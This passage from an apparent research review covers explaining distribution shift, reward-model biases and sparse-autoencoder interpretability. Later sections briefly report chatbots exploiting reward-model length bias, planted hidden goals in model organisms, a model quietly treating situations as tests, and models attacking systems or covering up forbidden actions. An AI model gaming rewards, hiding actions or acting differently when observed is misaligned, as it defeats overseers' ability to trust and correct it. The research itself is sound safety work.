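SGShift did much better, but the test suited it because the researchers had introduced the changes by adding a term for each selected input, which is the form SGShift assumes. The decision tree, which Liu and colleagues had used for Puerto Rico, identifies groups of people rather than single inputs. The 2026 conference version of *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* reports that SGShift also handles more complex shifts and needs few cases from the new environment.

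With the real outcomes, updating a few inputs recovered much of the accuracy the old models had lost, and updating more helped little. This suggests that the shifts in these datasets involved few inputs, though the researchers warn that other shifts may involve many. In the COVID-19 data, the largest correction concerned respiratory failure, which predicted hospital admission less strongly after the Omicron variant arrived. That fits reports that Omicron infected the lungs less. Vaccination or more frequent testing could also have weakened the link.

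Like other methods that have no information about intensive care, SGShift would flag the scanner after both change A and change B, although only change B involves how staff use it. A portable scan multiplies the odds of disease by 13 at the original hospital, by 6.7 after change A, and by 1 after change B.

This may not matter for predictions at the new hospital until the hospital changes again. The correction is fitted to new outcomes, so it gives the right risks after either change. After change A, however, the corrected model will give wrong risks as soon as the share of patients in intensive care changes. After change B, the scanner no longer depends on intensive care, so a new share would alter the overall disease rate, but the scanner would remain as uninformative as before.

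## What can be learned about a shift before outcomes are known?

SGShift's corrections, like the other estimates of what caused a loss, need outcomes from the new environment, which often arrive late or never. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In the meantime, the model's developers have only the new inputs and the model's predictions. They can describe how the new inputs differ from the old ones and check whether the model responds to them differently.

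### Moving the old data onto the new

People usually compare two tables by looking at the average of each column. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2023) treats this as the simplest kind of *transport map*, a rule that moves the old data points so that they resemble the new ones.

Suppose half of a clinic's patients used to be 30 years old and half 50, and now half are 30 and half are 70. The average age has risen by 10 years, but adding 10 years to every patient gives ages of 40 and 60, which match neither new group. A map that leaves the 30-year-olds unchanged and adds 20 years to the 50-year-olds reproduces the new ages exactly.

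Kulinski and Inouye score a map T by how much of the difference it removes:

PercentExplained = 1 − W²(T(old data), new data) / W²(old data, new data),

where W² is the smallest average squared movement that turns one dataset into the other. In the clinic, W² starts at 200, because half of the patients stay put and half move by 20 years. After everyone has gained 10 years it is still 100, so the simple map explains 50% of the shift. The map with two groups explains all of it.

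A map that moves every point separately can explain the whole shift, but nobody could make sense of one for thousands of patients. Kulinski and Inouye therefore limit the map to either moving k groups of patients, each by a fixed amount, or changing only k columns. The user raises k until raising it further explains little more of the shift.

They tried this on men and women in the 1994 American census data that Budhathoki and colleagues also used. On average, women were 20 percentage points less likely to earn over $50,000 a year. In a map with four groups, the largest gap was among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where nearly 100% of men and 38% of women earned that much. But the method grouped people by income as well as age and education. It must have picked out men with high incomes, so the drop to 38% doesn't measure the gap between men and women of the same age and education.

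Simple maps explain much less when the data have many columns. A map that changed ten words explained 16.8% of the difference between online comments about women and those about men, in data with one column for each of roughly 30,000 words. For images, Kulinski and Inouye used a generative network to redraw tissue slides from one hospital in the style of another, much as DeGrave and colleagues had turned negative X-rays into positive ones. The redrawn slides showed that each of the five hospitals had its own typical staining strength.

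A transport map describes a difference without showing how it arose. The map turns the clinic's 50-year-olds into 70-year-olds, but the 50-year-olds may have moved to another clinic just as a retirement home opened next door. Another map could turn the 30-year-olds into 70-year-olds and the 50-year-olds into 30-year-olds. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) points out that infinitely many maps fit the same data, so choosing one requires assumptions about what stayed constant or what causes what.

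Kulinski and Inouye choose the map that moves the data least, which is reasonable but depends on the units. Unless one rescales the columns, recording age in months instead of years makes age count 144 times as much relative to the other columns. Kulinski and Inouye also warn that readers may mistake a map for a causal explanation when hidden confounders could have caused the change. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, add that the grouped maps capture only changes in averages and need two datasets of the same size. Their own toolbox includes typical examples, from which a user can learn that one dataset has fewer images similar to a given example.

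### Maps that change a person's sex

The map with the least movement can make strange changes. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (Stein, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a grouped map to turn low-income people into high-income people. The map explained 87% of the difference, but it changed the sex of 24.5% of the people, which doesn't help a policymaker who wants to raise incomes. Such maps can also be unstable. In another example, the map made one group three years younger, but after a small change to the data, it made them six years younger and changed women to men.

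To remedy this, Stein and colleagues name the groups that a map should preserve, such as men and women, and calculate PercentExplained within each. They then look for the map that scores best in its worst group. The table compares ordinary and group-aware maps, in percent.

| Data | Difference explained | Explained in the worst group | People or items with a feasible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 24.9 → 24.3 | 6.1 → 21.9 | 84.7 → 100 |
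| Breast tumours | 85.4 → 84.5 | 53.3 → 73.2 | 58.5 → 58.5 |
| Online comments | 12.7 → 6.2 | 3.9 → 6.2 | 57.5 → 61.8 |
| Animal photographs | 4.5 → 12.3 | −16.6 → −4.7 | 21.0 → 48.6 |

The worst group always did better with the group-aware maps, although where its score was negative, the map still moved it away from its target. For the comments, the group-aware map explained only half as much of the shift overall. The group-aware maps varied less on all four datasets under small random changes to the data, but more on two of them under the most damaging changes tested.

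Whether a map should change someone's sex depends on the map's purpose. Such a change is useless as advice on raising incomes. But if a clinic's data have changed because it now treats more women, a map that turns some men into women describes the shift correctly, and a map designed to match women with women will tend to hide it.

### Comparing concepts instead of pixels

Averages and maps are hard to read for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a person. In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise concepts, which are properties people can name, such as an object's shape, size and position. Concepts in this sense are unrelated to concept shift. They then used a separate statistical test for each concept to compare the network's answers on old and new images. A concept's score is its test statistic divided by the total for all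 concepts, so the scores add up to 1 and show which concept changed most.

On computer-generated shapes, the scores correctly identified size as the change when the researchers altered the sizes, and position when they moved the shapes. A rival method, which used only the predictions of a network trained to recognise shapes, mostly missed both changes. Recognising a shape does not require a network to keep track of its position.

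The method needs training images with a label for every concept. It would not detect a change in scanner noise or in the letter at the corner of an X-ray unless someone had labeled that feature. Adebayo and colleagues had the same problem when they used concepts to test for shortcuts.

### Descriptions in plain language

Language models can propose differences that nobody has listed in advance. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) showed GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and asked how the collections differed. Because ten texts are a small sample, a second model checked each proposed description on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, judging whether the description fitted one text better than the other. The paper then ranked the descriptions by how well they told the two texts in a pair apart.

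The researchers tested this on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described, and rated the results without knowing which system had produced them. In 7% of cases, at least one of the top five descriptions from a mid-sized GPT-3 on its own was close to the human one. Extra training and the second model's checks raised this to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%. The descriptions also pointed to possible shortcuts. For example, in a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, the contradictions contained more words like "not" and "never".

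Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022) did something similar for images in *GSCLIP*. They drew up thousands of candidate descriptions and tested them with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same numerical space. The top description was right for 39% of the pairs of image sets in one collection and 25% in another. The standard was lenient, because a description counted as right if it named a label of either set. Some candidates used the collection's own labels, so a right answer was always available.

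Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues had one model caption 20 images from each set and asked GPT-4 how the captions differed (*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, 2023). They then used CLIP and all the images to rank the proposed differences. On the hardest pairs of sets, which differed only subtly, such as people doing yoga in the mountains and people meditating there, the top description scored 61%, with half marks for a partial match, and the best of the top five scored 80%. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) reports better descriptions than this method in five of six comparisons. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) reports that telling the model what the user wants to find out also helps.

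*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that finds differences between two collections of text without first proposing what they might be. It runs each text through a language model and uses a sparse autoencoder to list which of about 61,500 named features are active. It then subtracts how often each feature occurs in one collection from how often it occurs in the other. In a comparison of answers from different chatbots, this method found larger differences than asking a language model did, at between an eighth and a half of the cost.

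The same features can reveal suspicious pairings within one dataset. Jiang and colleagues hid ten unusual texts among 990 ordinary ones, including Croatian texts full of emojis. Their method found the link between Croatian and emojis. A language model that read the texts directly found the planted links only when the texts were in certain orders.

### How accurate are the descriptions?

Zhong and colleagues marked the descriptions themselves, but in several later studies a language model marks each description by comparing it with the known answer. In Dunlap and colleagues' study, GPT-4's marks correlated at 0.80 with the average marks of four people. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, marked over 1,000 descriptions by hand, and their automatic judge gave the same mark for 80.3% of them. Because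 automatic marks are imperfect, a small difference in scores is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

The tests are also easier than real use, because nearly every image in a set shows the difference. Truetsch and colleagues made the task harder with pictures cut from driving data. With clean sets, the top-ranked description from their best methods scored about 60%. When they mixed in unrelated pictures, accuracy stayed fairly steady until these made up about half of each set, then fell quickly. No method was reliable for rare differences. In one driving dataset, 42 of 784,444 vehicles are ambulances, and if a new city had twice as many, these methods would almost certainly miss the change.

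Models that describe how two sets of pictures differ can also report differences that aren't there. After two sets were completely shuffled together, a model that was given 100 pictures from each and ranked its own proposals still reported the original difference in 35% of cases. Presumably it detected the two kinds of picture but didn't account for both sets now containing the same mix. Using a separate model to rank the proposals on all the pictures guards against this error.

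Nobody knows the right answer in real use, so a developer has to look for outside evidence. Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, as a company might before sending its cars to a new city. Five of the top eight descriptions concerned construction work, and the researchers found support for all eight in the dataset's labels or in public statistics. Some of this support was weak. For the description about T-shirts, they cited the two cities' average temperatures, which make the difference plausible but don't show that it appears in the pictures.

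Even a correct description of a change doesn't show that the change affects a particular model. Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on the studies by Zhong and by Dunlap, described a test for this in a talk, *Distribution Shift Through the Lens of Explanations*. The researchers used descriptions to identify a shortcut, then built a dataset in which the shortcut no longer worked, and the model's performance fell. They also tried to use heat maps and similar explanations to predict how models would behave after a shift, but the results were largely negative, consistent with the doubts about attributions on images.

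### Has the model's behaviour changed?

Attributions may be more useful for tables, where each input has its own meaning. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) use Shapley values as attributions, which here give each input a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. They calculate these values for old cases that the model was not trained on and for new cases, then train a classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. If the classifier's AUROC is close to 0.5, the model is using its inputs much as before. If it is higher, the classifier's weights show which inputs the model now uses differently.

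Suppose a model predicts an 80% risk for patients who have both a fever and a portable scan, and 10% for everyone else. At first, half the patients have a fever and half get a portable scan, independently of each other. Then the hospital starts using the portable scanner for exactly the patients with a fever.

| Patients | Old share | New share | Predicted risk | Attribution to fever (points) | Attribution to scanner (points) |
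|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and portable scan | 25% | 50% | 80% | +26 | +26 |
| Fever only | 25% | 0% | 10% | +9 | −26 |
| Portable scan only | 25% | 0% | 10% | −26 | +9 |
| Neither | 25% | 50% | 10% | −9 | −9 |

Half of the patients still have a fever and half still get a portable scan, so checking each column separately does not reveal the shift. But two of the four attribution patterns have disappeared. A logistic regression trained on the two columns would do no better than chance at identifying which period a patient came from, while one trained on the attributions would have an AUROC of 0.625.

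Mougan and colleagues show the same effect with two numerical inputs whose correlation rises from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases from each period, testing each input separately gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, but testing the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

In the fever example, simpler checks would also have worked. The average prediction rises from 27.5% to 45%, and a domain classifier that can combine columns would detect that every patient with a fever now has a portable scan. But predictions can stay the same while the reasons for them change. Suppose a model adds a household's gas and electricity use to predict its energy bill. If people switch from gas heating to electric heating, the attributions will shift from gas to electricity even if the predictions hardly change.

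Attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so a perfect comparison of the inputs would catch every change that attributions do. But attributions leave out changes in columns the model ignores, which would otherwise set off false alarms. They also miss the cause of a shift if only those columns record it. For example, if a hospital records who is in intensive care but the model doesn't use that column, attributions can show that fewer patients get portable scans but not that intensive care has shrunk.

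Mougan and colleagues trained a model on census data from California in 2014 to predict who commutes for more than 20 minutes. Compared with the training data, the model's attributions differed least for California in 2018 and most for Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status. These results are plausible, but they don't show how much worse the predictions were. For income predictions in the same two places, Liu and colleagues had traced most of the lost accuracy to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, which can't be detected from attributions.

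### Why the average prediction moved

The first sign of a shift may be that a bank's model starts to approve more loans. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) traces such a change in the average prediction to particular groups of people. The method starts from a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree's average prediction depends only on the share of cases with a yes at each question, so any change in the average must come from changes in those shares. The method uses Shapley values to divide the change among them.

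In the fever example, the tree might first split patients by whether they have a fever, then split those with a fever by whether their scan was portable. The share of patients with a fever stays at 50%, but the share of feverish patients with a portable scan rises from 50% to 100%. ShapShift would attribute the entire 17.5-point rise to the change in this second share.

A different tree could make the same predictions by splitting on scanner type first. ShapShift would then attribute the whole rise to an increase in fever among patients with portable scans. Both accounts are arithmetically correct, but the first suggests a new scanner policy and the second suggests a change in the patients. ShapShift can't show which account is right, because a tree's splits need not follow the order of causes.

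Most models are not single trees. For a collection of trees, Bewley and colleagues analyse each one and keep the tree that leaves the least of the change in predictions unexplained. In a model of 100 trees that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant, the average prediction fell by 25.3 points between January 1989 and later dates. The worst tree left 31.2% of the change unexplained, and the best left 0.4%. The analysis of the best tree attributed most of the fall to a single feature of the cells. For neural networks, they grow a small tree to imitate the change in predictions.

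The researchers tested ShapShift on 250 shifts between American states and years. On average, it left less than 6% of the change unexplained for each type of model. They also compared it with two methods adapted from Kulinski and Inouye's transport maps. For this comparison, they changed one factor at a time in the data and checked whether the predictions moved as each explanation implied. The median correlation was 0.998 for ShapShift, and 0.875 and 0.755 for the transport methods, which also took about ten times as long. However, the scores aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers tested ShapShift by reweighting cases and the transport methods by altering them.

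Even when we can explain a model's predictions almost completely, we still do not know whether they are right. If the model predicts more disease because the patients really are sicker, it does not need repair.

### A shift that leaves no trace

Suppose the original hospital in the scanner example keeps half of its patients in intensive care, but staff start choosing the scanner by tossing a coin. Half of the scans are still portable, so the inputs look the same as before. The model hasn't changed, so its predictions and attributions are also the same. But the choice of scanner no longer depends on whether the patient is in intensive care. The disease rate is now 45% with either scanner, and the accuracy of the rule "portable scanner means disease" falls from 78% to 50%.

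For any model f, predictions f(X) and attributions S(f, X) are calculated from the inputs X. If P(X) stays the same and only P(Y | X) changes, everything calculated from X has the same distribution as before. A monitor without outcomes therefore raises the alarm exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed. This is why the input-only monitor in *When to Trust a PFN* missed nearly all of the label swaps.

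Mougan and colleagues accept that their method can't detect concept shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) says it is impossible to judge a loss of performance without outcomes or further assumptions. The usual assumption is that the relation between inputs and outcome has stayed the same, at least after correcting for a few variables. A developer who assumed this after the coin tosses would see no difference to correct for and still report an accuracy of 78%.

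The limit depends on what the hospital records. If it records who is in intensive care, the developer can easily see the change without any new diagnoses, because the share of intensive care patients with a portable scan falls from 90% to 50%. If the disease rates in intensive care and on the wards have not changed, the developer can also calculate the new accuracy from the old diagnoses.

Without such a record, a few outcomes can usually reveal a loss of accuracy this large. Among 50 newly diagnosed patients chosen at random, the old accuracy would give about 39 correct predictions and the new one about 25, and random variation would rarely hide that difference.

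## Can explanations find confounders in language models?

A table has one column for each input, so a developer can look for the column that changed. A language model receives plain text, where a confounder can affect any word. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have tried to translate these numbers into concepts that people can name and, if necessary, remove.

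### Gender in place of profession

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell from a biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It named the right profession for 61.9% of them, but its answer matched the person's gender ("professor" for a man, "nurse" for a woman) in 87.4% of cases. It was therefore right for about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but for only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

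Gender is a confounder here if it influences both the words in a biography, such as "she", and the person's profession. The researchers made the link between gender and profession perfect by leaving out female professors and male nurses.

### What reward models learn from raters

A reward model gives each of a chatbot's answers a score, and developers train the chatbot to score highly. The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one. It usually assumes that

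P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a lead of one point it is 73%.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters tend to choose longer answers and answers that match the user's beliefs. Thoroughness may confound the effect of length, since thorough answers are usually longer and raters usually prefer them. The effect of agreement may have no confounder. If raters simply like answers that agree with them, agreement causes their choice, and a reward model that favours it predicts the raters correctly and misleads only a developer who wanted it to measure truth.

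*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such features affect the scores. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, turn them into lists, or add jargon, flattery or vague claims. A second rewrite removed the feature, so both versions in each pair had been rewritten by the model. They tested four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and the list in 89.5%. Across all five features, their choice conflicted with the majority of three human raters in 39.4% of cases.

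The figure for lists is weaker evidence of a fault than it looks. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters picked the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where the other answer had none. A model that had learned exactly this preference would give lists a bonus of about 0.64 points, so it would score the list higher in every pair that differed in nothing else. The people in the experiment also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those pairs. The results for jargon and vagueness are better evidence of a fault, because there the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The chatbots acting as judges preferred flattering answers in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

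Training a chatbot against a reward model also creates a distribution shift. If longer answers score higher, the chatbot can raise its score by padding its answers, and length then no longer indicates thoroughness. This resembles change B in the scanner example, when staff began using portable scanners for nearly everyone. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which such training greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data.

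Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was labelled as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test stayed about the same. But removing a bias can remove useful information. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also made the models less accurate overall. On prompts where raters favoured the longer answer, failures more than doubled. The paper also argues that correcting one bias can shift a chatbot towards exploiting other biases during training.

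Even the direction of the length effect depends on the task. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions to math problems. This might be partly because harder problems tend to need longer solutions.

These tests start with a feature that someone already suspects. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also starts with a list of suspected features, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search that needs no such list. In a set of human preferences, the search found that length and formatting predicted which answer people had chosen. Apologetic refusals were a very strong predictor in questions about safety, but refusing may well be the right answer to a dangerous request. The search used only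 the preference data, so it shows what a reward model could learn from them, not what any particular model did learn.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Looking inside a model for features that nobody has listed is harder, because single neurons rarely have a clear meaning. The same neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. If x is the list of numbers for one token, the autoencoder expresses it as

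x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error,

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, fᵢ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training makes the squared error small while penalising the total activity f₁ + f₂ + ….

Suppose a token's activity is two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), with coefficients that add up to 7. Or it can use 5 times (0.6, 0.8), for a total of 5. The penalty is lower for the second description, which uses only one feature.

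Another design fixes the number of active features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studied a news article classifier that represents each token by 768 numbers. The autoencoder had 6,144 features, 8 of which could be active for any one token.

A person or another language model names a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. For instance, one feature in the news classifier responds to sports statistics. The name is a guess from examples. The autoencoder also fails to capture some of the model's activity, and in Marks and colleagues' autoencoders this error accounted for 1% to 15% of its variation.

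### Removing the gender features

Marks and colleagues used such features to repair the biography classifier, with a method they call SHIFT. They first looked for features that affected its predictions. The effect of feature i on a biography x is

effect = m(x with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x),

where m is the classifier's error on that biography. Calculating this separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimated it from gradients at ten points between zero and the feature's actual activity. This is Integrated Gradients applied to features instead of pixels. The comparison value of zero, which caused trouble with inverted colours, makes more sense here because it means that the feature is absent.

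The search returned 67 features. The researchers read examples of each from the Pile, a large collection of text, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. They set these 55 to zero and tested the classifier on the balanced biographies. They then retrained it on the original, confounded data with the features still set to zero.

The table compares SHIFT with other approaches. "Matches gender" should be 50% for a classifier that ignores gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

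| Method | Right profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed with the help of balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
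| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With further training, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, and it needed no labeled examples of female professors or male nurses. The concept bottleneck, which lets the classifier use only how similar a text is to each concept on a list, achieved much of the improvement without a sparse autoencoder. Removing neurons worked poorly, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose which ones to remove. They gave up on judging neurons by hand because very few were interpretable.

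This is one of the best results for explanations so far, because the problem could not have been solved from the training data alone. Gender and profession coincided completely in that data, as the source collection and the diagnosis did in the first COVID-19 data. Such data can't show that "she" has nothing to do with being a nurse, so SHIFT relies on a person who knows this.

But the people who judged the features had also built the dataset, so they knew that gender was the confounder. A fairer test would give the features to someone who didn't know. Gender is also easy to recognise as irrelevant. A feature that responds to the name of a hospital would be harder to judge, since it could reflect either a nurse's work or where someone collected the biographies. The experiment covered only two professions and one small model.

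Removing gender does not always improve accuracy. The figures in the table imply that for male professors and female nurses, the original classifier is right about 99% of the time and the retrained one about 95%. The original would therefore do better where more than about 94% of people fit that pattern. Anywhere else, the retrained classifier should do better, often by a lot.

### Do the features survive a shift?

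In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with clear meanings work in more environments than a language model's raw internal activity. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict something about a text from that activity, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page. Some probes received the raw activity and others received a selection of up to 128 features. The probes with features did better on only 2.2% of the datasets.

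An earlier study found a slight advantage for features, but on only one dataset. It used each feature's strongest response anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they applied the earlier approach to 60 datasets, features did better than ordinary probes 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing features with weaker probes.

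In eight of the tasks, the researchers also tested the probes on texts unlike those in training. They changed the language in three tasks, and altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in three others. The remaining two used more extreme versions of the original texts. Logistic regression on the raw activity generally performed better under these shifts than probes that used features.

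One possible reason is that the probes relied on features with only an accidental link to the answer. To check, the researchers had one language model describe the eight most useful features in a task and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC under shift by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. These gains were small compared with the performance the probes had lost.

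The bigger problem was that relevant features stopped working. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" did this with an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French ones. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Its description was correct only for the texts it was based on.

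The sparse autoencoder's features did help to find a shortcut in the data. In a task about telling human texts from a chatbot's, one feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The chatbot's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that an ordinary probe can reveal the same shortcut, since it responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. However, they tried this only after they had found the shortcut with the sparse autoencoder. The comparison is fair as a test of what the tools can do, but it doesn't show that someone using only the ordinary probe would have thought to run this check.

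These results are compatible with the biography experiment. Marks and colleagues' original classifier was itself a simple model of the raw activity, and it failed because nothing in its training data separated gender from profession. Accidental links were not the main cause of failure in the shifted tasks, so removing them could not help much. Sparse autoencoders apparently don't make predictions more robust by themselves, but they can let a person remove a confounder if that person recognises its features.

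### One feature with two readings

It is hard to tell what a feature represents when two concepts always occur together. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender for the doctor, and the model chooses the masculine. Suppose a neuron causes this choice, and that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron could represent "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or "man", in which case it may only be expressing a gender stated in the text. Telling these apart requires a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor or a doctor who isn't a man, because the training data contains neither.

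Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's inner workings should be falsifiable, reproducible by other researchers, and able to predict how the model will behave on new inputs. They think many current claims do not meet these standards. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours at once, the same change can work on one text and fail on a similar one, and different features can seem to control the same behaviour. The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the texts it learned from. In one study they cite, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web pages.

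Their position paper doesn't measure how often claims fail in these ways, but its warning applies to confounders. If an autoencoder were trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, it might combine gender and profession into a single feature, and removing that feature would remove both. Marks and colleagues reduced the risk of misreading their features by examining them on text from the Pile, where the two concepts presumably often appear separately. In effect, they used a second environment to interpret the features, though they needed no labels from it.

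The living-room feature fails the condition about prediction because its description wrongly implied that it would respond in French. Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool that ranks features by how often a classifier is wrong about the texts that activate them, which could point to a shortcut that has stopped working. Five PhD students explored the news classifier with it and found the rankings useful. But some doubted the quality of the autoencoder, partly because of a similar problem: features did not respond as expected when the students typed in their own examples.

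### Behaviours that researchers plant

To measure how often a tool uncovers hidden behaviour in language models, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. They usually take a finished model and train it a little further on examples of an odd behaviour, then check whether the tool reveals it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a blind test of this kind in which teams used sparse autoencoders, among other tools, to discover that a model had a hidden aim of pleasing reward models.

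Szablewski and colleagues examined whether such successes depend on how the behaviour got into the model. They trained 61 models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food or to mention submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. They trained another 96 models to imitate the answers of models that already had one of the behaviours.

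One of their tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An automated investigator used its answers to guess the behaviour. On average, the investigator was right 41.1% of the time for models trained directly and 16.3% for those trained by imitation. When the researchers worked the behaviour into one stage of a model's original training, which is probably closer to how real faults arise, it was right 10.8% of the time. Other tools' results also varied widely with the training method, and which methods made the behaviour harder to identify changed from one behaviour to the next.

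Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The strongest results generally came from comparing the trained model with its version from before the training, but a developer who suspects a confounder usually has no version of the model without it. The same problem limited the use of Adebayo and colleagues' heat maps.

A high score on planted behaviours may therefore depend more on how the behaviours were planted than on how good the tool is. This finding only partly applies to confounders, because the models were small, with about a billion adjustable numbers, and a fondness for submarines is not a shortcut. In the biography experiment, the link with gender was also in the classifier's training data from the start. But the link was perfect, and a real confounder that accounts for only a few points of accuracy could be much harder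 to spot among thousands of features. A more convincing test would use several confounders of different strengths, introduce them in different ways and keep them secret from the people who read the features.

### The tools in late 2026

By then, two leading companies had moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to methods it can test on practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people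 who read only the text may miss a fault.

Newer tools put a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must contain. But this training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers had to check them in other ways, such as by varying the prompt.

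They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found signs that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, automated investigators did better with the tool's descriptions than without them. The benchmark result is encouraging, but researchers had again planted the fault.

The descriptions can also reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model has inferred it from context. That could alert a developer to a possible confounder but, as with hospital cues in X-ray networks, it wouldn't show that the model's answers depend on that trait. The developer still has to change the gender in the text, or switch off the activity that represents it, and see whether the answer changes.

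The Jacobian lens, one of the tools in Szablewski and colleagues' tests, identifies the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a preliminary result that the lens works better when it discards groups of activations that produce poor readings.

According to Lindsey, as models do more reasoning without writing it down, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect their internal activity directly. The team also uses interpretability to work out why models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both uses concern misbehaviour rather than confounders, so success there will be weak evidence of how well the tools would detect a reward model's preference for long answers. Comparing pairs of answers that differ only in length remains the more direct test for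 that preference.

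## Do explanations improve the decisions people make?

Developers can compare pairs of answers, but doctors who receive a prediction can rarely run such tests. They may, however, know something that the model's data don't record. In the scanner example, the model predicts a 73% risk of disease for anyone with a portable scan. After change B, when staff use portable scanners for nearly everyone, a doctor who sees only "73%" has no reason to doubt it, but one who sees "73%, because the scan was portable" can remember the new policy and disregard the prediction. A patient who learns the reason can contest it.

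This argument holds only if the explanation identifies the cue the model actually used and the reader knows that the cue is no longer reliable. Explanations helped in this way in a well-known case from the 1990s.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

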